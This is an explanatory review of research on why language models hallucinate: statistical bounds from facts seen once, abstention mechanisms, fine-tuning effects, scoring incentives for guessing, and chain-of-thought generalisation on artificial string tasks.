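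The full theorem for arbitrary facts also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, to allow for chance. With a singleton rate of 20% and no calibration gap, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues prove that the result can't be improved much. A learner that memorises every answer it sees, and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else, is perfectly calibrated and has an error rate close to the singleton rate.

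Any probability distribution over whole documents is also a series of next-word probabilities, so from a purely statistical point of view, these errors don't depend on writing one word at a time. This is an objection to the popular explanation that a model hallucinates because, once it has written "Adam Kalai was born on", it has to continue with some date. But Kalai and Vempala allow that writing word by word may matter for real models, which have limited computation for each word.

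### What the proof assumes

The bound depends most on the assumption about calibration. It requires the model to be calibrated only at the single threshold that separates accepted from rejected answers, and Kalai and colleagues show why pre-training should produce this. If the model were miscalibrated at that threshold, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted answers by some constant and rescaling the rest would improve its predictions of its training text, and training should find such a simple improvement. They also cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Those results come from multiple-choice questions with four options, so they are only indirect evidence about birthdays.

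A large calibration gap lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate, but not necessarily the actual error rate. An overconfident model can have a large gap and still make many errors.

The proof also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. When there is a partial pattern, a model can make fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who eat the same lunch every day. PopQA's questions about countries are similar, because a model can often guess the country from the name.

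The formula gives a high minimum error rate only when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. If the question asks only for the month of birth, there are 11 wrong answers for each right one, and a misclassification rate of 10% guarantees an error rate of at least 10.9%, before subtracting the calibration term. For a true-or-false question, the formula doesn't guarantee any errors. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions with one right answer, which doesn't need the calibration term.

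Another assumption is that the training text is free of errors. If it isn't, a model is likely to repeat some of them, and its error rate should be higher. The 2023 proof defines a "fact" as anything that the source of the training text could produce. Its theorem therefore counts statements that the source could not produce, and these are falsehoods only if the source is reliable and complete.

The training examples must be independent draws from a source that doesn't change. Real text changes over time, and developers remove duplicates from it, so the singleton rate of a finished corpus may be a poor estimate of how much is missing. Users' questions must also come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when they don't, but there could also be fewer. For example, if most users ask about Einstein's birthday, the error rate will be far below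 the singleton rate.

The remaining assumptions are simplifications. One is that each fact can be written in only one way, and Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when there are several. The 2023 version also assumes that each document contains at most one fact, and Kalai and Vempala concede that models might hallucinate less if documents contained several.

The bound is a minimum for an ideal learner, so it can't account for errors on facts that the training text repeats. Kalai and Vempala say that most references to books and articles appear in several places, such as other papers, publication indexes and authors' own web pages, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Smith and colleagues found that models do invent them, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. The theory also doesn't cover the recall failures in WikiProfile,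 because those models had apparently stored the facts. It explains errors on truly obscure facts, such as those in Li's last tier, better than it explains most errors about subjects on Wikipedia.

### Patterns that a model cannot represent

Models can also make errors when there is a pattern to learn. If no model of a given type can separate valid answers from invalid ones, the misclassification rate stays high no matter how much data there is, so the bound implies a minimum error rate.

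Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose a trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model gives the same probabilities for the next word in each. If the two sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. More training text won't help, but a model that uses more of the preceding words can get both right.

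Kalai and colleagues explain DeepSeek-V3's wrong counts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in the same way. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as eight separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells out the word letter by letter in its chain of thought and reliably finds one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3's errors came from how it handled the task, not from a lack of examples. Because the right answer follows from the prompt, a better model can eliminate this reasoning error, unlike an error about a birthday that was missing from its training data.

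Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts as another source of error. One example is the question of whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, which may be rare in training text. They offer no separate theorem for such cases. The bound assumes that prompts come from the training distribution, so it gives little indication of how much worse a model will do on an unfamiliar version of a task.

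### Experiments with facts seen once

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the theory on models small enough to train many times. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Every training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model trained on 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 new ones. Miao and Kearns controlled the singleton rate by changing how often statements were repeated.

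As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate (the share of generated statements that were false) rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) says this result agrees with the prediction. The direction does agree, but the size is less informative, because a 50% hallucination rate at a 100% singleton rate is compatible with the bound only if miscalibration is about 50 points. Miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate, but Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets that they used the bound as a guide rather than testing it strictly.

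Another difficulty with the bigram test is that these models choose the year from the genre alone, so they can give a familiar film the year of a different one. This error occurs because the model is too weak to capture the pattern, and it would become rarer as repetition left fewer distinct films to confuse. Part of the upward trend may therefore be unrelated to unseen facts. Miao and Kearns report the same qualitative results with trigram models, but these have a similar weakness.

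They also fine-tuned four small transformers (the type of network behind current chatbots) on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. In the results they show for T5-Small, training data with fewer singletons led to fewer hallucinations and better accuracy.

To test the role of calibration, Miao and Kearns kept the singleton rate fixed and repeated some of the training examples several times, which makes a model overconfident about them. If the theory is right, a model miscalibrated in this way can hallucinate less. In one run with T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. The effect depended on the model and on when the examples were repeated.

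| Examples repeated | Hallucination rate in T5-Small and T5-Large | Hallucination rate in GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Late in training | Fell | Rose |
| Early in training | Little or no change | Fell by 8–10% |
| Both early and late | Little or no change | Little or no change |

These results fit the bound, which allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but does not require it to. GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, improved much less. A model can also lower its hallucination rate in this experiment by generating the repeated biographies more often, without becoming more accurate about the others. Miao and Kearns warn of this bias and compare it to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

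Neither experiment measures how many arbitrary facts appear only once in the text used to train a large model. A larger corpus won't necessarily have a lower singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the sample grows.

### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the theory of computation to reach the broader conclusion that a language model used as a general problem solver must sometimes hallucinate. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a "ground truth function", which assigns the correct output to every input. Their conclusion rests on a proof that no language model can learn every computable function.

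According to the survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), the central step is diagonalisation. In its simplest form, we list all possible models and all possible questions. We then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question, whatever its design or training data.

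This proves that errors exist, but not that they are common. The proof constructs the truth so that each model gets some question wrong, but that question may be one nobody would ever ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction in its title. The bound from singletons is more useful here because it gives an error rate and identifies the facts at risk.

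The survey also cites the theorem as a reason to rely on outside help, such as retrieval. That is good advice for other reasons, but the theorem also applies to a model with a fixed database. Such a model is still a computable system, so the same construction would produce a question that it answers incorrectly.

Another objection is that if hallucination means any disagreement with the correct output, then "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever there is a correct answer, though most people would not call it one. Kalai and colleagues accept that some problems, such as decrypting a message without the key, are too hard to compute, but they treat "I don't know" as a valid response to them.

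### How abstention escapes the bound

Kalai and Vempala state that, despite their paper's title, their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

The bound does not force such a system to make errors, because the system has a large calibration gap. Suppose that a model has memorised every birthday in its training text and always abstains on the rest, and that the singleton rate is 20%. The model gives each of its responses with high probability, so all of them pass the threshold. Only about 80% of the source's responses pass, because the source also gives birthdays that the model has never seen. The gap is therefore about 20 points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to zero.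 The gap arises because the model abstains where the source would have given a date, not because the model is overconfident in the ordinary sense.

*Innovation* (2026) reaches a related result without assuming calibration. It assumes instead that all statements absent from the training data are equally likely to be true. If at most 1% of them can be true, a model whose output is 20% such statements has an expected hallucination rate of at least 19.8%. Miscalibration therefore helps only if it leads the model to generate fewer new statements, for instance by abstaining or by repeating its training data.

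A base model learns to abstain about as often as people do in its training text, whether or not it has seen the answer. People seldom start a sentence about someone's birthday and then write that they don't know the date, so the model seldom abstains either. Post-training can teach a model to abstain when it hasn't learned a fact, although most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

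## Why models guess instead of declining to answer

A model that lacks a fact can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, and the statistical bound on errors about unseen facts does not apply when it abstains. Chatbots sometimes abstain, so they must have some internal mechanism that separates the questions they answer from the ones they decline. Researchers have found part of this mechanism in several models. It depends heavily on whether a name is familiar, which is an unreliable guide to whether the model knows the particular fact a user wants. Training also affects how readily a model answers when it has little relevant information.

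### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this mechanism in small open models, mainly Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a film as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then searched the model's internal activity for features that were active on one group but not the other.

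Some features worked for all four kinds of subject. In Gemma 2 2B, a "known" feature was active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and an "unknown" feature was active on the altered title "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled name "Michael Joordan".

To test whether these features affect refusals, the researchers artificially increased them one at a time while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. The model normally declined some of the questions, but it declined almost all of them when the "unknown" feature was increased. In a separate example, the same change made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers changed the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" feature, refusals fell sharply. Increasing the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it led the model to make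 up an answer to a question it had previously declined, about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

The increases were about twice the size of the model's total activity at that point in the network, so the experiment shows that these features can control refusals, but not how much they do so in ordinary use. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base model, which suggests that post-training attaches refusals to a signal of familiarity that pre-training has already produced.

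Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features pushes the model to reply that it has too little information. When a question mentions someone the model has a lot of information about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this default and the model answers. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate these features, so the model declines to name his sport. When researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

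The same error can occur without any interference. Anthropic found that Claude may recognise a name but have no other information about the person. The familiar name then suppresses the refusal, and the model generates a plausible answer. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous image recognition paper by other people. It declined the same question about a less well-known researcher. Such errors could be common, since even famous subjects have obscure facts associated with them. However, the evidence comes from a few short prompts and a method that captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

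Models may also have some information about whether a particular answer will be wrong. In the chat version of an older Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature whose activity just before the answer could be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They excluded refusals, so the model had answered all of these questions anyway. Such a signal is of little use unless training has taught the model to abstain in response to it.

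### Obscure real things and invented ones

If hallucinations simply became more common as questions got further from the training data, models should do worst on things that don't exist, because no training text describes them. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, separate from their main benchmark. For art and for research, they used the same templates to write 50 questions about obscure real works and 50 about invented ones. The real works were pieces by lesser-known artists shown in local galleries, and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other 150 questions covered extremely obscure or invented facts in geography, history and science, without matching real and invented items.

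In both fields, the models hallucinated more on the obscure real works and declined to answer more often on the invented ones. The difference in how often they tried to answer was probably even larger than the difference in hallucinations, because any direct answer about an invented painting is false, while some answers about a real one will be correct.

Fan and colleagues hypothesize that an invented work leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one often leaves some. They suggest that the obscure work puts the model in a "dangerous middle zone", where it has enough information to make a guess worthwhile but too little to make it reliable. This hypothesis fits the evidence on known-entity features well, but the experiment did not examine the models' internals. Another possible explanation is that some of the invented titles sounded made up.

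Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, found a similar pattern in a larger test. They gave 14 models, with thinking off, 750 questions in each of four categories: invented things, obscure true facts, events after the training cutoff, and a document with the answer removed. They scored the models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for abstaining or hedging, avoiding false answers, and being well calibrated. The models scored lowest on obscure true facts, averaging 0.395. This is weaker evidence than the paired test, because the four groups of questions did not share templates and the score combines several kinds of behaviour.

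Models' scores on invented things ranged from 0.106 to 0.932, and models with higher scores also tended to score well on obscure facts (correlation 0.91). Models therefore seem to differ in how readily they answer in general, as well as in what they have stored.

### How fine-tuning teaches a model to guess

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on questions with correct answers, some of which the model has never learned. It can still learn what answers to the unfamiliar questions usually look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the model then gives the same kind of answer whenever a question is unfamiliar.

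They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B several times and changing only the answers to unfamiliar examples. In one multiple-choice test, half of those answers were B and half were C, while the answers to familiar examples were spread evenly from A to D. On familiar test questions, the model still favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards half B and half C.

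The researchers then trained three versions of the model on trivia questions. The first was trained to give the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions regardless of familiarity, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The "I don't know" examples therefore taught the model when to abstain only if they were paired with unfamiliar questions.

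Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied what happens when a model learns new facts during fine-tuning. They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, each question 170 times, with varied prompts and some randomness. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different proportions of unknown facts.

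The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. With longer training, it learned them all and got worse at other questions. A simple formula explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

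where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the set is unknown and the model learns all of it, the formula predicts a loss of about 4 points. This is close to what happened in one such experiment, where accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data.

The model even became worse at recalling facts it had previously recalled very reliably. When Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on unknown facts, its accuracy on these best-known facts was 95.6% at the best stopping point but 55.8% after the full training. Accuracy also fell on types of question that did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

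The researchers think the model learns a general habit of giving answers its knowledge doesn't support. But the model answered every question in these experiments, before and after the damage, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that it became more willing to guess. The new facts may have interfered with recall instead. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that names from newly learned facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

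Another experiment by Gekhman and colleagues provides better evidence about guessing. They took the training set of half known and half unknown questions and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The table shows the results at the best stopping point, as shares of all test questions.

| Answers given for the unknown half in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
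| The correct answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, while right answers fell by about 7 percentage points. The model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, compared with the roughly 43% expected if it had abstained at random, so it had learned to some extent which questions to decline. With longer training, its accuracy on answered questions stayed the same and it abstained slightly more often. These results come from one model and short questions, and they may not apply to long answers that mix known and unknown facts.

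### How scoring rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame part of the problem on benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score is p for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering is better unless p is zero. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the expected score becomes p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Answering then scores better on average than declining only if p is above 50%, and the birthday guess has an expected score of −0.99. More generally, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, a model should answer only when p is above c/(1 + c). For a penalty of 9 points, that threshold is 90%.

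Kang and colleagues tested this incentive by training Llama 2 7B with RL on trivia and multiple-choice questions, using two sets of rewards that differed only in the reward for abstaining.

| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AA-Omniscience | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Kang and colleagues, no credit for abstaining | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
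| Kang and colleagues, credit for abstaining | 2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |

Two models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, and each got a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess therefore had an expected reward of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. The first model got −3 for abstaining, which is worse than guessing, and the second got 0, which is better. As questions became less familiar, the first model made more random guesses and the second abstained more. Both still favoured the right answer on familiar questions.

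Kang and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that rewards can set the threshold at which a small model answers. The argument that benchmarks encourage guessing also depends on how developers use them, because a benchmark score does not itself change a model's weights. Benchmarks can have this effect if developers choose training methods and models by their scores, or use the same scoring rule as a reward in RL. Both are plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much these practices have contributed to guessing in commercial models.

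Penalizing wrong answers can also reverse the ranking of two models. In the opening section's table of two hypothetical models, model A had higher accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses one point, model B wins by 34 to 5.

### Wrong answers when the right one was available

When a model answers a question wrongly, sometimes it should have given a different answer rather than declined. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities that a model gave to all the first tokens that could begin an accepted version of the right answer. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 20%.

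The answer to one question was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model assigned a probability of 24% to "Saint", 13% to "C" and 12% to "St", all of which begin accepted names for the building. The correct answer had about 50% in total, but the most probable single token, at 31%, was "Mos", which begins a wrong answer. The model answered wrongly because the software always picked the most probable token.

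In nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models, commitment failures made up between 16% and 47% of wrong answers to short questions. Both their share and their number rose with model size. Between the Llama models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, commitment failures increased from 401 to 780, while total errors fell from 2,559 to 1,659.

These figures probably overstate how often the right answer was available. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token matched the right answer, but the rest of the answer was wrong. For instance, the model wrote "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model was close to naming Adam Smith, because many other names start the same way. The failures in which the first token was already wrong are stronger evidence that the right answer was available, but they made up only 3% to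 10% of all wrong answers.

Post-training seems to make this problem harder to detect. In these clearer failures, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with size from 31% to 57% among post-trained Qwen models, but stayed at about 30% among base models of the same sizes. Yeom and colleagues conclude that post-training makes larger models commit more strongly to an answer, whether or not it is right. A rule that tells a model to abstain when its top token has a low probability would therefore miss more errors in the larger models. Even when the rule caught an error, the model would still not have answered the question correctly.

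### Accuracy, guessing and self-knowledge

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. In November 2025, when Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It reports accuracy, the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly), and a net score from −100 to 100 that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

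Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It must therefore answer about 12% of all questions wrongly and abstain or give a partial answer on about 9%, which puts its hallucination rate above 50%. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, so they answer at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever their accuracy.

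LFM3-1.7B ranks third, with a hallucination rate of 8%, and has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small probably stores few of the answers to difficult questions, so its low rate must come mostly from abstaining. Similarly, in the 2025 results, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, while three Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates.

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it recognizes which questions it would get wrong and abstains on them, or just because it abstains more often. Suppose that a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it always answered. It could avoid every error by abstaining on the 50 questions it would get wrong. If it instead abstained on 50 questions at random, it would avoid about half of its errors but also give about half as many right answers.

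| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Abstains on 50 questions at random | 25 | 25 | 50 | 33% | 0 |
| Abstains on 40 it would get wrong and 10 it would get right | 40 | 10 | 50 | 17% | 30 |

Abstaining at random cuts the hallucination rate by two-thirds without any self-knowledge. The net score is better at detecting this, but a model can also raise its net score without self-knowledge. A model that would get only 20 of the 100 questions right has a net score of −60 if it always answers and 0 if it declines everything. A high net score doesn't prove self-knowledge, because it can come mostly from having the facts. Claude Fable 5.2 would still have had a net score of about 58 if it had answered the questions it declined and got them all wrong, so most of its score comes from the facts it has.

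Şenol and colleagues measured abstention and calibration separately. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86% of their questions, the highest share, but its calibration was unremarkable when it answered. GPT-5.4-mini abstained or hedged on only 28% and had the second-best calibration. Across the 14 models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.33, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.67, so the study is too small to show whether they are related. The study's automatic labels also understated abstention and hedging by about 14 percentage points on average, compared with human labels on a sample of answers, and the size of the error differed between model families.

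The most direct way to test whether a model knows what it knows is to give it matching questions that it should and shouldn't answer. Şenol and colleagues did this only for questions about documents. The models abstained or hedged on 96.6% of these questions when the answer was missing from the document, and answered 99.2% correctly after the researchers restored it. This shows that the models weren't refusing everything, but noticing a gap in a supplied text is a different task for a model from noticing a gap in what it learned in training. The test had no matching answerable questions for invented things, obscure facts and recent events, so a model that always declined would have received a perfect score for restraint on those topics.

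## Reasoning errors on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks

Guessing and abstention matter most when a question asks for a fact the model may not have. A reasoning problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so a wrong answer has to come from a mistake in the working. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that a chain of thought works only to the extent that the task resembles the model's training examples. They hypothesize that the model generates steps like those it saw in training, so on an unfamiliar task its steps are still fluent but no longer fit the problem. They expect this failure to depend on how much the task differs from the training data, not on the model's size or design.

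### Two operations on strings of letters

To control that distance, Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on DataAlchemy, a set of artificial problems they built. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Each problem consists of a short string of letters and a list of operations. F1 replaces every letter with the one 13 places further on, returning to A after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. If the problem is to apply F1 and then F2 to APPLE, the model has to write NCCYR as its reasoning and CCYRN as its answer.

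The table shows how often the whole output was right, steps and answer together, as the test moved away from the training examples.

| Test compared with training | Example | Fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Same operations in the same combination | Train on F1–F1, test on F1–F1 | 100% |
| New combination of operations seen in training | Train on F1–F2, F2–F1 and F2–F2, test on F1–F1 | 0.01% |
| One operation never seen | Train on F1–F1, test on F1–F2 | 0% |
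| No operation seen | Train on F1–F1, test on F2–F2 | 0% |

Models trained on three of the four combinations of F1 and F2 were tested on the fourth, F1 applied twice. This should turn APPLE into NCCYR and then back into APPLE, because moving each letter 13 places twice takes it once around the alphabet. The models always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost never the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models copying the most similar sequence from training, F1 followed by F2, which would end in CCYRN.

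Even the 0.01% is probably a coincidence, because some strings give the same result under both operations. Zhao and colleagues noticed that both turn ANAN into NANA, so a model that applies the wrong one still gets the right answer. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 have this property, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the reported figure.

Models trained only on F1–F2 showed the opposite mismatch when tested on F2–F1. Their answers were right 100% of the time and their steps 0% of the time. The two operations give the same result in either order, turning APPLE into CCYRN, but the models wrote NCCYR as the intermediate step instead of PPLEA. Zhao and colleagues then added a third operation that reverses the string. Shifting APPLE and then reversing it gives AELPP, while reversing and then shifting gives LPPAE. Models trained on one of these orders and tested on the other got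 both the steps and the answer wrong.

Changing the length hurt accuracy just as much. Models trained on four-letter strings got every four-letter string right but scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. They tended to add or drop letters until the string had the familiar length. Training on text cut into pieces of varying length helped, but padding every example to one fixed length did not. Models trained on tasks with a fixed number of operations also failed when tasks needed more or fewer, so these failures can't all come from errors that build up over a longer chain.

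To test changes in format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the test questions. Accuracy fell steadily as they altered more tokens, and insertions lowered it the most. Changes to the letters or the operation labels lowered accuracy much more than changes elsewhere in the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a few examples of the operations it had failed on, and it quickly learned to handle them when these examples made up about 0.015% of the data. Fine-tuning helped less with unfamiliar strings. When the new training strings differed from the test strings in three places, accuracy stayed near its lowest level.

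### What the small models were never told

Two of the zeros in the table were unavoidable. A model trained only on F1 has seen no examples of F2, and nothing in the label shows what F2 does. A person with the same examples would also score 0%, because the meaning of F2 is then an arbitrary fact, of the kind that Kalai and colleagues analyse, and can't be worked out by reasoning. The same is true of some tests with new letters. To a model trained from scratch, A and N are just two tokens, and it can learn that F1 turns one into the other only from examples.

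The failure on F1–F1 is better evidence, because the model had seen both operations in both positions and still failed to reuse a step. But a model that has seen only three combinations has little reason to learn that each label stands for a separate operation, because it can get every training example right by treating each pair of labels as one command. The right answers with wrong steps have a simpler explanation. When every training example is labeled F1–F2, the model can ignore the labels, and it will then apply the same operations to examples labeled F2–F1.

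On this view, the small share of examples needed to fix the errors counts partly against Zhao and colleagues' interpretation that fine-tuning only widens the range of familiar tasks. If so few examples let a model carry out an operation on a huge number of other strings, the model has learned something general about the operation and was missing only the meaning of an instruction.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two models pre-trained on large amounts of ordinary text, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B. Both reached 100% accuracy on familiar combinations. On new combinations, Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%, and both scored 0% or almost 0% when an operation was new. With noise in 5% of the question, accuracy fell to 32% for Llama and 10% for Qwen. So size and broad pre-training do not prevent these errors in a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples.

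This is weaker evidence about how such models reason in normal use. Before fine-tuning, their answers to these problems were random, because "F1" has no meaning outside DataAlchemy. Someone who wanted the operation carried out would describe it in words that are common in the model's training data. The noise test also has the same problem as the typos in exam questions, because if software deletes a letter from APPLE, the model can no longer recover the original string.

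### Why the theorem doesn't settle it

Zhao and colleagues support their hypothesis with a theorem. If the loss on any one question (a numerical measure of how wrong the output is) lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2B × distance + B√(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. The distance is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of examples. It runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

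The inequality is an upper limit on test error. It allows error to rise with distance, but a model with zero error at every distance would also satisfy it. Zhao and colleagues would need a lower limit to prove that errors must rise. In their second theorem, the chance of success falls exponentially as a task contains more new letters, operations and combinations. But the proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by some factor below one, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

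The upper limit is also uninformative in the cases that matter most. With B = 1 and a distance of 0.1, the middle term lets the error rise by up to 0.2. At a distance of 0.5, the term equals 1, the highest possible error, so the inequality is true of every model. Dropping the factor of 2, which is mathematically valid, would help with partly overlapping distributions, but not with ones that don't overlap. Total variation also ignores similarity, so two sets of addition problems with no problems in common are at a distance of 1, the same as a set of addition problems and a set of French poems.

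The proof also mishandles the last term, so the argument has to rest on the experiments rather than the theorem. The proof treats the model as fixed before the training examples are drawn, but training fits the model to those examples. A model that memorises its training set and answers everything else at random has zero training error. With a large n and a distance of zero, the formula would then imply almost no errors on new questions, which is false unless most of them repeat training questions.

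### New tasks made of familiar steps

A different theory of chain of thought explains how a model can solve problems that are entirely absent from its training data. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, imagine a model trained only on products of single digits, multiplication by 10, and addition. It has never seen a product such as 7 × 26, but it can get there in four steps:

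1. 7 × 2 = 14
2. 10 × 14 = 140
3. 7 × 6 = 42
4. 140 + 42 = 182

Each step is a familiar kind of question, even though the whole problem is not. Zhang and colleagues show that the model's expected error is at most the sum of two parts. The first is its error on the last question when all the earlier steps are right, which is small if that question resembles the training data, even when the original problem does not. The second comes from earlier mistakes that lead the model to a wrong last question, and it can grow with the number of steps. By Zhao and colleagues' measure, the training and test problems here are as far apart as possible, but a model with perfect elementary arithmetic would still make no errors.

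The theory assumes that some method breaks the problem into the right sequence of smaller questions. For multiplication, the schoolbook method does this. On an unfamiliar problem, finding the method may be the hard part, and a model that picks the wrong one can fail even if it carries out every step correctly.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) tested the reuse of steps with problems much like those in DataAlchemy. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small pre-trained model, on strings of six symbols and five operations: reverse, substitute, duplicate, deduplicate and rotate. After each step, the model wrote down the current string and the remaining operations.

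When the fine-tuning data contained only single operations, the model still solved 92% of problems with three operations in a row. A version trained to give the answer without intermediate steps solved 11%. In another test, Liang and colleagues excluded one operation from all the longer examples, so it appeared only by itself. Accuracy on three-step problems was between 94% and 99.5%, depending on which operation they excluded. It was lower on longer chains, at 67% to 87% for nine steps.

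These results are hard to reconcile with the 0.01% that Zhao and colleagues found for a larger model from the same family. The written record of the current state explains little of the difference. Removing it from Liang and colleagues' format lowered accuracy only from 97% to 96% on three-step problems (though from 85% to 68% on seven-step ones), and DataAlchemy's examples also include the current string and the remaining operation. The variety of the training data is a more likely cause. Liang and colleagues' model saw five operations in many arrangements, often alone, so it had to treat them as separate. It may also have known from pre-training what "reverse" means. On this account, resemblance to the training data still matters, but the model needs to be familiar with the individual steps and with the fact that they can be rearranged.

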